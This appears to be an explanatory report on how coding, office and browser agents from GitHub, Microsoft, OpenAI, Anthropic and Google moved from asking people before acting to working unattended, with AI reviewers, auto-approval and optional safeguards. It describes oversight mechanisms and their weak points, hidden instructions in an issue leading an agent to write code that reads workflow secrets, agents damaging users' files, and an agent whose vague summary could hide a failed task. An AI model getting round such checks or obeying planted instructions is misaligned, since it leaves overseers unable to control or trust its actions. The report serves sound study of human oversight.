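| Operator, January 2025 | Remote browser | None | Confirmation, logins by hand, watch mode | After an order or message |
| Deep research, February 2025 | OpenAI's servers | Clarifying questions | None | Before use |
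| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Virtual computer | None | Much as for Operator | Before use for documents; afterwards for purchases |
| Atlas agent mode, October 2025 | User's own browser | None | Confirmation of many important actions; watching on some sites | As for ChatGPT agent |
| Workspace agents, April 2026 | OpenAI's cloud | Builder set the steps | Where the team required it | Depended on the permissions |
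| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Cloud or user's computer | Optional | At the level the user or employer chose | Depends on the permissions |
| Dots, September 2026 | Each dot's cloud computer | User sets goals and rules | Approval for sensitive actions | Depends on the permissions |

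## How did coding assistants become background workers?

Like ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot went from returning text to carrying out tasks, but programmers already had a way to check finished work. Copilot's background agent submits its work as a pull request, and GitHub designed most of the agent's safeguards around what must happen before someone merges it. By late 2026, customers could turn off several of those safeguards.

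### From completion to agent mode

GitHub's first addition to its grey-text completions was a chat window, announced in March 2023 and made generally available that December. A programmer could ask why a test was failing and get an explanation with a block of corrected code. This gave the programmer more to read than a one-line completion did, but the code still had no effect until they inserted it.

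Agent mode removed that step. GitHub previewed it in February 2025 and began offering it to all users of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, in April. If a programmer asked for a dark theme, for example, Copilot decided which files to change, edited them in the programmer's own copy of the project, read any error messages and tried again. It asked before running commands. The programmer now saw most edits after Copilot had made them, but could undo them. Colleagues saw nothing until the programmer shared the code.

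On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced a "coding agent" that ran in the cloud instead of on the programmer's computer. GitHub (2025) invited customers to assign it issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests) "just as you would another developer". At first only Enterprise and Pro+ customers could use it, but GitHub extended it to all paying subscribers that September (*Copilot coding agent is now generally available*, 2025). It is on by default for individual subscribers, but companies need an administrator to enable it. GitHub renamed it the "cloud agent" in spring 2026.

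### Who introduced what

GitHub made code completion popular, but other companies sold background agents before it did. Cognition, a start-up, announced Devin in March 2024, more than a year before GitHub announced Copilot's coding agent. Devin worked in the cloud with its own command line, editor and browser, and users gave it tasks by chat message. Cursor, a code editor that the start-up Anysphere launched in 2023, developed more like Copilot. It began with completions and chat, gained an agent inside the editor in late 2024, and added cloud agents in mid-2025.

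In February 2025, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, an agent that ran from the command line on the programmer's machine. OpenAI released its cloud agent, Codex, on 16 May, reusing the name of the model behind the original Copilot. GitHub's agent came three days later, and Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* presented it as a direct competitor to Codex.

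Several companies launched agents in the first half of 2025, probably because models had become good enough. A gradual change in what programmers would accept would not easily explain so many launches at about the same time.

Many teams already stored and reviewed their code on GitHub, which gave it an advantage. In November 2026, LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s'insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* described GitHub as still catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and as betting on its controls on agents.

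### One task, from issue to merge

Suppose an app prints dates in the wrong order in its exported reports, and a customer's complaint has become an issue. With GitHub's default settings, Copilot and the people on the project would handle it like this:

1. A programmer assigns the issue to Copilot. He or she needs write access, which is permission to change the project's code.
2. Copilot adds an eyes emoji to the issue. It starts a virtual machine (a temporary computer in the cloud), copies the project onto it and searches for the code that formats dates.
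3. Copilot creates a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version alone, and opens a draft pull request. It adds changes as it works and keeps a log that the programmer can follow.
4. Copilot runs the project's tests and several security scans. It also gets comments from Copilot code review, a separate feature, and tries to fix any problems.
5. Copilot requests a review. The programmer can read the changes, edit them, or ask for others by mentioning @copilot in a comment.
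6. Someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows" to start the project's own automated checks.
7. Someone marks the draft as ready for review, which Copilot cannot do.
8. If the project requires an approval, someone other than the programmer who assigned the issue has to give it.
9. Someone merges the pull request, and the corrected date format joins the main version.

In a project with automated checks, people have to take at least four steps: assign the issue, start the checks, take the pull request out of draft and merge it. One programmer can do all four if the project does not require approvals. Reading the changes matters most, but GitHub's software cannot enforce it.

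The agent does not ask permission for each command it runs. Approval is less necessary because the agent works on a machthat GitHub destroys afterwards, much as ChatGPT's code tool ran in a sandbox. Copilot's sessions are also short compared with those of ChatGPT Work. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a hard limit of 59 minutes and advises users to split up longer jobs.

### What the original limits were for

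At launch, GitHub let the agent push code only to branches the agent had created. If the agent misunderstood the date problem and rewrote half the reporting system, the team could close the pull request and lose only time. TechRepublic's *GitHub Copilot's New AI Coding Agent Saves Developers Time* emphasised that the agent would not push code live without human review and could not approve its own work.

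The rule about workflows protected passwords and other secrets. GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, runs workflows when certain events occur, such as the arrival of new code. Workflows often have access to secrets because they may publish the app as well as test changes. Copilot's agent can't access those secrets unless someone specifically provides them, but it could write code that reads them when a workflow runs it. An attacker could try to cause this by hiding instructions in an issue. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* therefore tells people to inspect the changes before they start the workflows, and to be especially alert to edits to the workflow files.

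GitHub also did not count the requester's approval towards the number that a project required. Many teams require a second person to approve each change, and GitHub does not let programmers approve their own pull requests. Without the rule, a programmer could have asked Copilot to write a change and then approved it as though someone else had written it. For approvals, GitHub treats the requester as one of the authors, so someone else must still approve the change.

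This rule only has an effect if a project already requires approvals. Many small projects do not, so the person who asked for the change can merge it alone. GitHub applied each team's existing review policy to the agent.

### How the limits became optional

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced in March 2026 that administrators could let workflows run on the agent's code without a person's approval. GitHub said the change was meant to speed up work. When approval is required, a programmer who comes back to a finished task may find that the project's checks have not started because nobody approved them. Approval remained the default, and GitHub warns on the settings page that skipping it could give unreviewed code write access to the repository, where the project is stored, or access to its secrets.

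Administrators also gained control over the checks that Copilot runs on its own work. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), a team might switch off a security scan that takes too long on its project.

The limit on branches changed in the same month. Copilot used to open a second pull request on top of the existing one when a programmer asked for changes, and GitHub promised that the original would "remain untouched" until the programmer accepted them. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) explains that since 24 March, Copilot has added its changes directly to the existing pull request unless the user asks for a separate one. The main version of the project is as safe as before, but Copilot now changes the programmer's own branch before the programmer reviews the work, as in agent mode.

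GitHub's coding agent originally responded to review comments automatically, so a colleague could set it to work just by thinking aloud in a comment. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent*, after users complained, GitHub limited it to acting on comments that mentioned @copilot and came from someone with write access.

### Copilot as the approver

The most important change for human review came in September 2026. Copilot code review had previously left comments, which a team could ignore. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes a setting with which administrators can let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The setting is off by default. An enterprise can forbid it everywhere or let its organisations decide, and a repository's administrators can restrict it to certain files, so Copilot might approve edits to the documentation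 but not to the payment system. If anyone adds code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

GitHub did not say in that announcement whether Copilot can approve pull requests that it wrote. Copilot can review them, since GitHub has extended full automatic reviews to the cloud agent's work. If Copilot can also approve them, then in a project that requires one approval, a programmer could assign it an issue, let it write and approve the fix, and merge the fix without anyone else looking at it. The programmer's own approval still would not count, but that rule would no longer guarantee that a second person had reviewed the code.

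A second AI review is still useful because it may catch a bug that the first pass missed, and it covers every pull request. But if similar models write and review the code, they may share blind spots and misread an ambiguous issue in the same way. GitHub's *Application card*, a guide to the responsible use of Copilot's agents, tells customers to use Copilot code review "to supplement human reviews, not to replace them". A team that lets Copilot give its only required approval is going against this advice, even though GitHub sells the feature.

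Since September, Copilot has also marked its own review comments as resolved when it judges that new code addresses them, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). This saves people from clicking through stale comments, but a reviewer who reads only the open comments relies on Copilot to have closed the others correctly.

The last step, merging, can now happen without anyone present. GitHub's existing auto-merge feature merges a pull request once it has passed every required review and check. In the GitHub Copilot app, a desktop program for directing several agents, users can also turn on Agent Merge. GitHub says it reads the pull request, fixes whatever blocks it and merges it "as soon as GitHub allows". It can respond to reviewers' comments and failed tests. The cloud version fixes failed workflows and conflicts with other people's changes,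 and users can combine it with auto-merge.

Neither feature overrides a team's rules. If the project requires a person's approval, Agent Merge has to wait for it. But the user gives the instruction to merge in advance, perhaps before the agent finishes its changes, so the merged code may include changes the user has never seen.

### Autopilot in the editor

Agents that work on the programmer's own computer initially asked for permission more often than the cloud agent, because their mistakes are harder to contain. GitHub warns in the *Application card* that Copilot's command-line tool may propose deleting files or formatting a hard drive. By default, the tool asks before it edits files or runs commands that may be dangerous.

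Users can turn these prompts off. In Copilot's command-line tool, the "allow-all" option, also accepted as "yolo", grants every permission at once. The tool also has an "autopilot" mode, in which Copilot works through a task by itself, and GitHub says that people who use it will typically grant full permissions. The consultancy Xebia lists three modes in the Copilot app: Interactive, where the user and the agent work step by step; Plan, where the user approves a proposal first; and Autopilot, which it describes as fully autonomous. Claude Code and Codex can also work with few or no prompts.

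VS Code also has a mode that skips permission prompts, called "bypass permissions". In June 2026, GitHub gave companies a way to block such modes for their employees in both VS Code and the command-line tool (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). The block covers the option that grants all permissions at once, but not narrower ones, such as the option that allows every tool.

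Pull requests offer much less protection when Copilot runs on Autopilot on a programmer's own computer than when it runs in the cloud. A colleague can still catch a bad function before the merge, but a pull request won't show that Copilot deleted the programmer's personal photos.

### More agents for each person

GitHub's more recent products are designed for one person to direct many agents. In the Copilot app's "projects", which GitHub (2026) introduced on 28 October, a user describes a goal, and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs, across several repositories if necessary, and returns pull requests for review. The cloud agent can also start on a schedule or when someone opens an issue, so a person sets up the trigger once instead of assigning each task.

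In November, GitHub (2026) announced that VS Code would show users which of their agent sessions needed attention first. This is mainly useful to programmers who run more than one agent. It helps them find the decisions that are holding up work, but it may miss an agent that has misunderstood its task and not reported a problem.

Agents now start 40% of pull requests, according to *GitHub Universe*, Constantin's (2026) report from GitHub's October conference. That is a large share for a kind of product that barely existed two years earlier, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those pull requests people read before merging.

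### Which rules are fixed

The table shows how much of the process a customer could change by late 2026. The rules on branches, drafts, merging and the requester's approval apply to the cloud agent.

| Rule | Status | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can push to only one branch per task | Fixed, though it may now be a person's branch | GitHub |
| The agent cannot take its pull request out of draft or merge it | Fixed | GitHub |
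| The requester's approval does not count | Fixed | GitHub |
| A pull request needs an approval at all | Setting | The project's administrators |
| Required approvals come from people | Default | Administrators, within their company's policy |
| Workflows wait for a person | Default | The project's administrators |
| Security scans and an AI review run before handover | Default | The project's administrators |
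| Copilot asks before risky actions on the user's computer | Default | The user, within the employer's policy |

The fixed rules mostly restrict what the agent can do. They are useful because they stop it from merging its own work into the main version of a project, but they do not by themselves guarantee that a human reviews that work. Although GitHub says a human must review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, its software can only ensure that a person has marked the draft as ready and ordered the merge. The team's settings determine whether anyone else has to look at the changes, as they did before Copilot.

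## How did office assistants and browsers take on whole tasks?

Most office work has no equivalent of the pull request, so companies building office and browser agents relied mainly on action review. In late 2026, Microsoft's main office agent still asked for approval by default before sending an email, but users could skip this step in several ways.

### Agents built in Copilot Studio

Microsoft 365 Copilot at first drafted text in documents and emails. In November 2023 Microsoft added Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own agents, such as one that looks up a customer's order and opens a support ticket.

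Before one of these agents calls an outside service, Microsoft's Copilot shows the user the data to be sent and asks for permission. Users can normally choose "always allow" for requests that only read data, but not for requests that create, change or delete something. OpenAI had made a similar distinction for custom GPTs.

Administrators could soon approve an agent in advance so that its actions needed no further confirmation, according to Devicebase's *Admins can now pre-approve specific agents* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's release notes from that August. An employee might then use the agent without ever seeing a prompt.

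A year later Microsoft planned a change in the opposite direction, a setting that would let an agent's builder require a person's approval before the agent uses a particular tool, such as one that processes payments. The agent would pause at that tool regardless of its instructions. The roadmap entry schedules the release for September 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). This is a firmer guarantee than OpenAI gave for Operator, which relied on the model to recognise which steps needed approval.

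### Copilot Tasks

In early 2026 Microsoft previewed Copilot Tasks to a small test group. The tool worked through a browser in Microsoft's cloud and could watch for new apartment listings, cancel subscriptions and draft replies to email, once or on a schedule. Barry reported in *Microsoft Copilot Tasks Stops Talking and Starts Doing* that it prompted users for approval before consequential actions such as sending a message or making a payment.

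Milan Parikh, a data architect whom Barry interviewed, was more worried about errors that nobody notices. For example, an agent cancelling a subscription might skip a confirmation step because the checkout page has changed, and the task would look finished when it had failed. A permission prompt would not prevent this, because the user wanted the subscription cancelled and would have said yes. Copilot Tasks wrote a summary after each job, but Parikh thought a line like "subscription managed" would be too little, because users need to know what the agent did and how to reverse it.

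### What Cowork does, and when it asks

Copilot Cowork brought delegation into Microsoft's main office product. Microsoft built it with the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork and opened it on 30 March 2026 to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme. Microsoft released it generally on 16 June (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*).

Microsoft's announcement, *Copilot Cowork*, includes the example of a crowded calendar. The user asks for help with the week. Cowork reads the schedule, asks what the user wants to prioritise, picks out conflicts and low-value meetings, and proposes changes. Once the user approves, it declines or moves the meetings and adds blocks of time for focused work. This gives the user a form of plan review as well as action review.

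Longer jobs in Copilot Cowork can take hours. They run in Microsoft's cloud and continue when the user's computer is off, according to IDM's *Microsoft Rolls Out Autonomous Copilot Cowork Agents*. Cowork can search a company's files, gather financial reports and plan its next steps in the background. The side panel logs its progress, though Microsoft notes in the preview documentation that it doesn't show some operations, such as running scripts, as individual steps.

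Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026) lists actions that require explicit approval:

- sending emails or Teams messages
- scheduling, declining or rescheduling meetings
- editing or moving files

By August, when Cowork could also use websites, Microsoft's list of actions that require approval included making purchases, sending personal information to outside websites, changing accounts, and submitting sensitive material such as government forms. Cowork may hand control back to the user for some of these instead of asking for approval. The prompt for an email or a meeting shows a preview of the content, and a label shows the risk level of any action rated above low.

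### Who answers for Cowork's actions

Microsoft's August 2026 help page *Get started with Cowork* tells users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." Users, who in 2023 were responsible for what they did with a draft, are now also responsible for what Copilot does with their accounts, including mistakes it makes after misreading a request.

On the same help page, Microsoft asks users to monitor results closely and warns that hidden instructions could deceive Copilot. But in its guide for companies adopting Cowork, Microsoft says of Chat that "You're in the loop" and of Cowork that "You can step away". A user who has stepped away can come back to approve an email, but can't do much close monitoring.

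### Looser and tighter approvals

When users approve an action in Cowork, they can choose "Don't ask again" to skip the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. During the preview, they could choose "Approve All" when several requests were waiting. For scheduled tasks, Cowork may collect approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended.

Users can tighten their control over the agent by pausing its work at any time or by naming in the request further actions they want to approve. Microsoft suggests naming these actions in its adoption guide. This is weaker than the switch in Copilot Studio because it depends on the agent following an instruction.

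Microsoft's descriptions make the process sound stricter than this. Its *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) tells users, "You approve each action before it happens." In its responsible-AI documentation, Microsoft promises that Cowork takes no sensitive action without explicit consent, a few lines after explaining "Don't ask again". Both statements can be accurate if one click counts as consent to every similar email in the conversation. But the user may never have read the later emails, so consent alone does not meet the human-review norm.

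### Changes since August 2026

In late August Cowork began to use the customer's own browser. In *Copilot Cowork browser use*, Nopanen (2026) tested the feature and described how it opens a hidden tab in Microsoft Edge, with the user's sign-ins, while the user follows its progress in the conversation. Administrators have to turn the feature on. Because the tab is hidden, Cowork's users depend more on the approval prompts than users of Atlas, which OpenAI had designed to pause on financial sites until the user was watching.

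Cowork also needed its user less often to start work. By September, a task could begin when an email or Teams message arrived. The limit on scheduled prompts rose from five in the preview to 25 by November. Microsoft's *What is New in Copilot Cowork* explains that before an event-driven task sends a message or changes a record in another system, it prepares the action and waits for approval. Heil (2026), in *Copilot Cowork Governance*, adds that the task doesn't wait if the user authorised the action in advance.

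A bigger change began in October, when Microsoft started letting Copilot create, update and delete data in other companies' services, such as the project tracker Jira. The feature became generally available on 9 November. By default, Copilot asks for approval before each change, and the user can grant it once, for the conversation or always. If the service's publisher alters the tool, Copilot asks again. Heil, a specialist in Microsoft's office software, found no documented setting that lets an administrator require approval or remove the "always allow" option.

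This produces an odd ranking of risks, in which a user's waiver for an email ends with the conversation, but a waiver for deleting a Jira record, where the service offers that tool, can last indefinitely.

In November Microsoft also made it easier to move from asking to delegating. It put Chat and Cowork behind a single text box. According to *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026), Copilot may recommend moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, but the user has to agree. For Frontier customers, Cowork also suggests tasks based on their email, meetings and chats, and starts one when they pick it.

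Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) reported that nearly 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Cowork. Microsoft sells the product, and its figure counts companies, so an employer with 100,000 staff may be included even if only one small team uses Cowork.

### Microsoft's own Autopilot

Nadella said in 2023 that AI was moving "from autopilot to copilot". On 17 November 2026 Microsoft began offering Frontier customers an agent called Autopilot. Users give it a name and a goal, such as keeping a purchase on schedule, and it works towards the goal for days or weeks. It has its own identity in the company's systems, so colleagues can write to it in Teams. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, as saying that the autonomy and flexibility of such agents also made them "absolutely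 terrifying to an IT admin".

Microsoft kept some checks. In a demonstration, Autopilot filled in an expense report from receipts in the user's inbox and asked before submitting it. But Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators decide whether the agent needs approval to act. As with pre-approved agents in 2025, someone other than the user can make that decision.

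### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic introduced computer use on 22 October 2024, before Microsoft or OpenAI, but sold it to developers as a component. Developers decided whether to include permission prompts, though Anthropic advised them to have a person confirm steps with real consequences, such as making payments or agreeing to terms of service.

Anthropic released a Claude extension for Chrome in August 2025, at first to 1,000 subscribers, with a built-in rule that Claude ask before publishing something, buying something or sharing personal data. Claude Cowork followed in January 2026 as a preview for Max subscribers on Macs. It worked on files in folders the user had chosen and asked before significant actions. In October 2026, Anthropic changed the default for permission prompts in its Claude apps.

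Google took a similar approach. In December 2024 it gave a group of testers Project Mariner, a browser agent that worked only in the tab the user had open and asked for confirmation before a purchase. In January 2026 it added "auto browse" to Gemini in Chrome for paying subscribers in the United States. This agent could carry out a task across several sites and paused before buying something or posting on social media. For offices, Google released Workspace Studio in December 2025. Employees could describe an automation in ordinary language, and Gemini would run it whenever, for example, a certain kind of email arrived.

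The table compares the approval rules at launch.

| Product | Launch | First users | When a person had to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, computer use | October 2024 | Developers | Up to the developer |
| Google, Project Mariner | December 2024 | Selected testers | Before sensitive actions, such as purchases |
| Anthropic, Claude for Chrome | August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Before publishing, buying or sharing personal data |
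| Anthropic, Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Max subscribers with a Mac | Before significant actions |
| Google, auto browse in Chrome | January 2026 | Paying subscribers in the US | Before sensitive actions, such as purchases and social media posts |
| Microsoft, Copilot Tasks | Early 2026 | Small test group | Before consequential actions, such as messages and payments |
| Microsoft, Copilot Cowork | March 2026 | Frontier customers | Before messages, meeting changes, and editing or moving files |
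| Microsoft, Autopilot | November 2026 | Frontier customers | Depends on the administrator's settings |

The companies' products mostly asked for approval before the same actions. Microsoft's Cowork asked before the widest range, which included changes to meetings and files as well as messages. That may be because Microsoft sold Cowork to employers, who have shared calendars and documents to protect.

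### Why email kept its prompts longer than code

GitHub's cloud agent never asked for approval before each command, and manual approval stopped being Claude Code's usual default in August 2026. Cowork still asks before it sends an email. This may be partly because Cowork is newer, since it had been on general release for less than six months by December, while Claude Code kept its manual default for about 18 months. But OpenAI's agents have also asked before emails and purchases since January 2025, so Cowork's newness isn't the only reason.

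Much of the difference comes from how easily a mistake can be undone. A team can close a bad pull request, but it can't take back an email that a client has read, and getting a refund for a mistaken purchase may depend on the shop.

It doesn't explain why Cowork asks about meetings, which a user can easily move back. The effect on other people seems more important here, since five colleagues may have rearranged their afternoons by the time the user notices the mistake. By contrast, an agent's code usually affects nobody else until someone merges it. But Microsoft hasn't applied this reasoning consistently, because deleting a Jira record can also disrupt a whole team.

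Users are also better at judging an email than a command. The preview shows the recipients and the text, and the sender can usually tell at a glance whether both are right. A programmer who sees one command out of a hundred may have little idea whether it helps with the task, and learns more from running the tests at the end. Asking about each command therefore takes more attention than asking about each email, and catches fewer mistakes.

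That advantage depends on the emails being simple and few. If Cowork attaches a sales forecast, the user can check the address in a second but might need an hour to check the figures. *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Autopilot prepared 40 Teams replies and queued them for its user to review. Each reply is easy to judge, but the user may become habituated and check less carefully well before the fortieth.

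## What happened to the permission prompt?

Programmers faced frequent approval requests before office workers did, because a coding agent can run a hundred commands in an afternoon. For its first year and a half, Claude Code required users to approve most commands by default. By late 2026, a second AI model decided whether to allow commands in new sessions, unless the user or their employer had chosen otherwise.

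### Asking before every command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, describes the original default settings as "purposefully conservative". Claude could read the project's files, but it asked before changing any file or running almost any command. To fix one failing test, it might ask to run the test, ask to edit a file and then ask to run the test again. Anthropic acknowledged that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

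Users could reduce the number of prompts by answering one with "Yes, and don't ask again" or by writing an allow rule, which lets Claude run certain commands without asking. A rule that covers only the project's tests removes little protection, but one that covers every command beginning with "python" removes nearly all of it, since a Python program can do almost anything on the computer that its user can. Users could also switch to "bypass permissions" mode, which turns off almost every prompt.

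By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for commands, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules as broad as the Python one. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules, but either way, at least about half of the people who wrote rules had allowed practically everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, but this includes anyone who once waived the prompt for something harmless.

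OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

These shortcuts sometimes led to damaged files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on auto-approve, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the command's effect clear. The paper covers only cases that went wrong, so its figures don't show how risky auto-approve is in ordinary use.

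### A second model takes over the approvals

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an alternative to both constant prompts and no prompts. An automated reviewer checks actions that could do damage, and when it blocks one, Claude looks for another way to do the job. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode was first available on the Team plan. Anthropic added it to the Pro plan in May, and in June extended it to customers who use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) records.

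OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Codex already worked in a sandbox and asked for approval only to go outside it, for instance to use the internet or edit a file in another folder. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval. Codex still asks the user before it operates an app on their computer through computer use.

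Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from Codex's use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused by Auto-review, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused by Auto-review, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions for the actions in the last three rows. Auto-review caused 3, which is 240 times fewer and close to OpenAI's general estimate of 200 times. The sandbox is a large part of the reason there were so few, because it had already made approval unnecessary for 93% of the actions. OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the task and on how a company sets up the sandbox.

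A user who expects 3 prompts rather than 720 doesn't have to stay at the computer. But all 3 concern actions the reviewer refused. If any of its 713 approvals was a mistake, the user would find out only from the result or the log.

### The new default

Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as *PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirmed that day. Anthropic had told Enterprise customers that it planned to make the same change for them within about a month, but it took slightly longer. Since 28 September, terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone has chosen another mode, according to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

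According to Anthropic, Claude Code still asks users for permission by default if their organisation is configured for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Any company's administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. This brought the change to people who don't program, few of whom would have written an allow rule. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations, so the apps lagged behind Claude Code on Enterprise plans.

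Anthropic also made auto mode easier to choose from the remaining prompts. When Claude asks to run a command, one of the answers is now "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When it presents a plan, the user can approve it and turn on auto mode with the same click. In auto mode, Claude Code still asks about some especially dangerous deletions. Since September, if the user doesn't answer within two minutes, it refuses the deletion and carries on, so that an unattended session doesn't get stuck.

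Auto mode reduces checking for people who read every prompt, but it can increase checking for people who had loosened their settings, because Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules while auto mode is on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls it a substantial improvement for someone who skips permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

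Changing the default is a poor way to reach users who had already made bypass mode their own default. They kept that setting, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. Users who had never changed the setting moved to auto mode automatically, including any who had been reading the prompts.

### Were people reading the prompts?

In March Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users were "clicking through reflexively".

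A high approval rate is weak evidence on its own that users have stopped paying attention. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them. Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI doesn't take this to mean that its reviews have become careless. The rise from 93% to 97% means that refusals fell by more than half, but this could be because users had become less careful or because newer models made fewer objectionable requests.

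Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them and 3% of the requests for individual permissions, so they were willing to say no. But someone who rejects a plan may only want to improve it, and Claude Code's option for doing so is "No, keep planning". A request to run a command seldom needs that sort of editing.

Plans are also easier to read. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), agents give users the most information when they show a plan or a preview of changes to a file. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on one line. Users may be ignoring prompts partly because the prompts give them little to judge.

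Computer security researchers had seen people tune out warnings long before coding agents existed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. Android users paid limited attention to apps' permission requests and often didn't understand them. People also paid less attention to repeated security warnings as they got used to them. The design of a warning affected how people responded, so inattention was not inevitable.

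A coding agent's requests are harder to judge than a phone app's request to use the camera, because the programmer has to work out both what a command will do and whether the task needs it.

Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

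Most of them said they saved their attention for requests that seemed important. Some 77% looked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts if people can recognise the dangerous ones.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

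Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't reliably check the actions they approved. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without checking it. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for this, because it doesn't show what else the agent did on the computer.

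Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that more warnings would achieve little, though it doesn't mean that learning about an incident makes people careless.

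Both academic surveys used unrepresentative samples of volunteers who described their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Still, the surveys support Anthropic's claim that many users approve actions without much thought. *Habituation at the Gate* reports a similar drift in the review of agents' pull requests.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not that it was about permission prompts, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the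 text on the screen had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which reviewed the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
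|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester allowed it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also gives a rough estimate of the effect of keeping both checks. If the testers had reviewed every command as well, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode stopped but only 5% of those it missed. People reviewing prompts in this way would have added little protection because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode.

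Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

This looks like habituation, but each session contained only one dangerous command, so the comparison seems to be between different testers rather than the same people at different times. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start.

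Habituation during the session doesn't explain most of the failure, even if it explains the whole decline, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before 50 prompts could have worn them down. Some may have already had a habit of clicking through prompts in their everyday work. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what it did to a test environment.

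### Does the study justify the new default?

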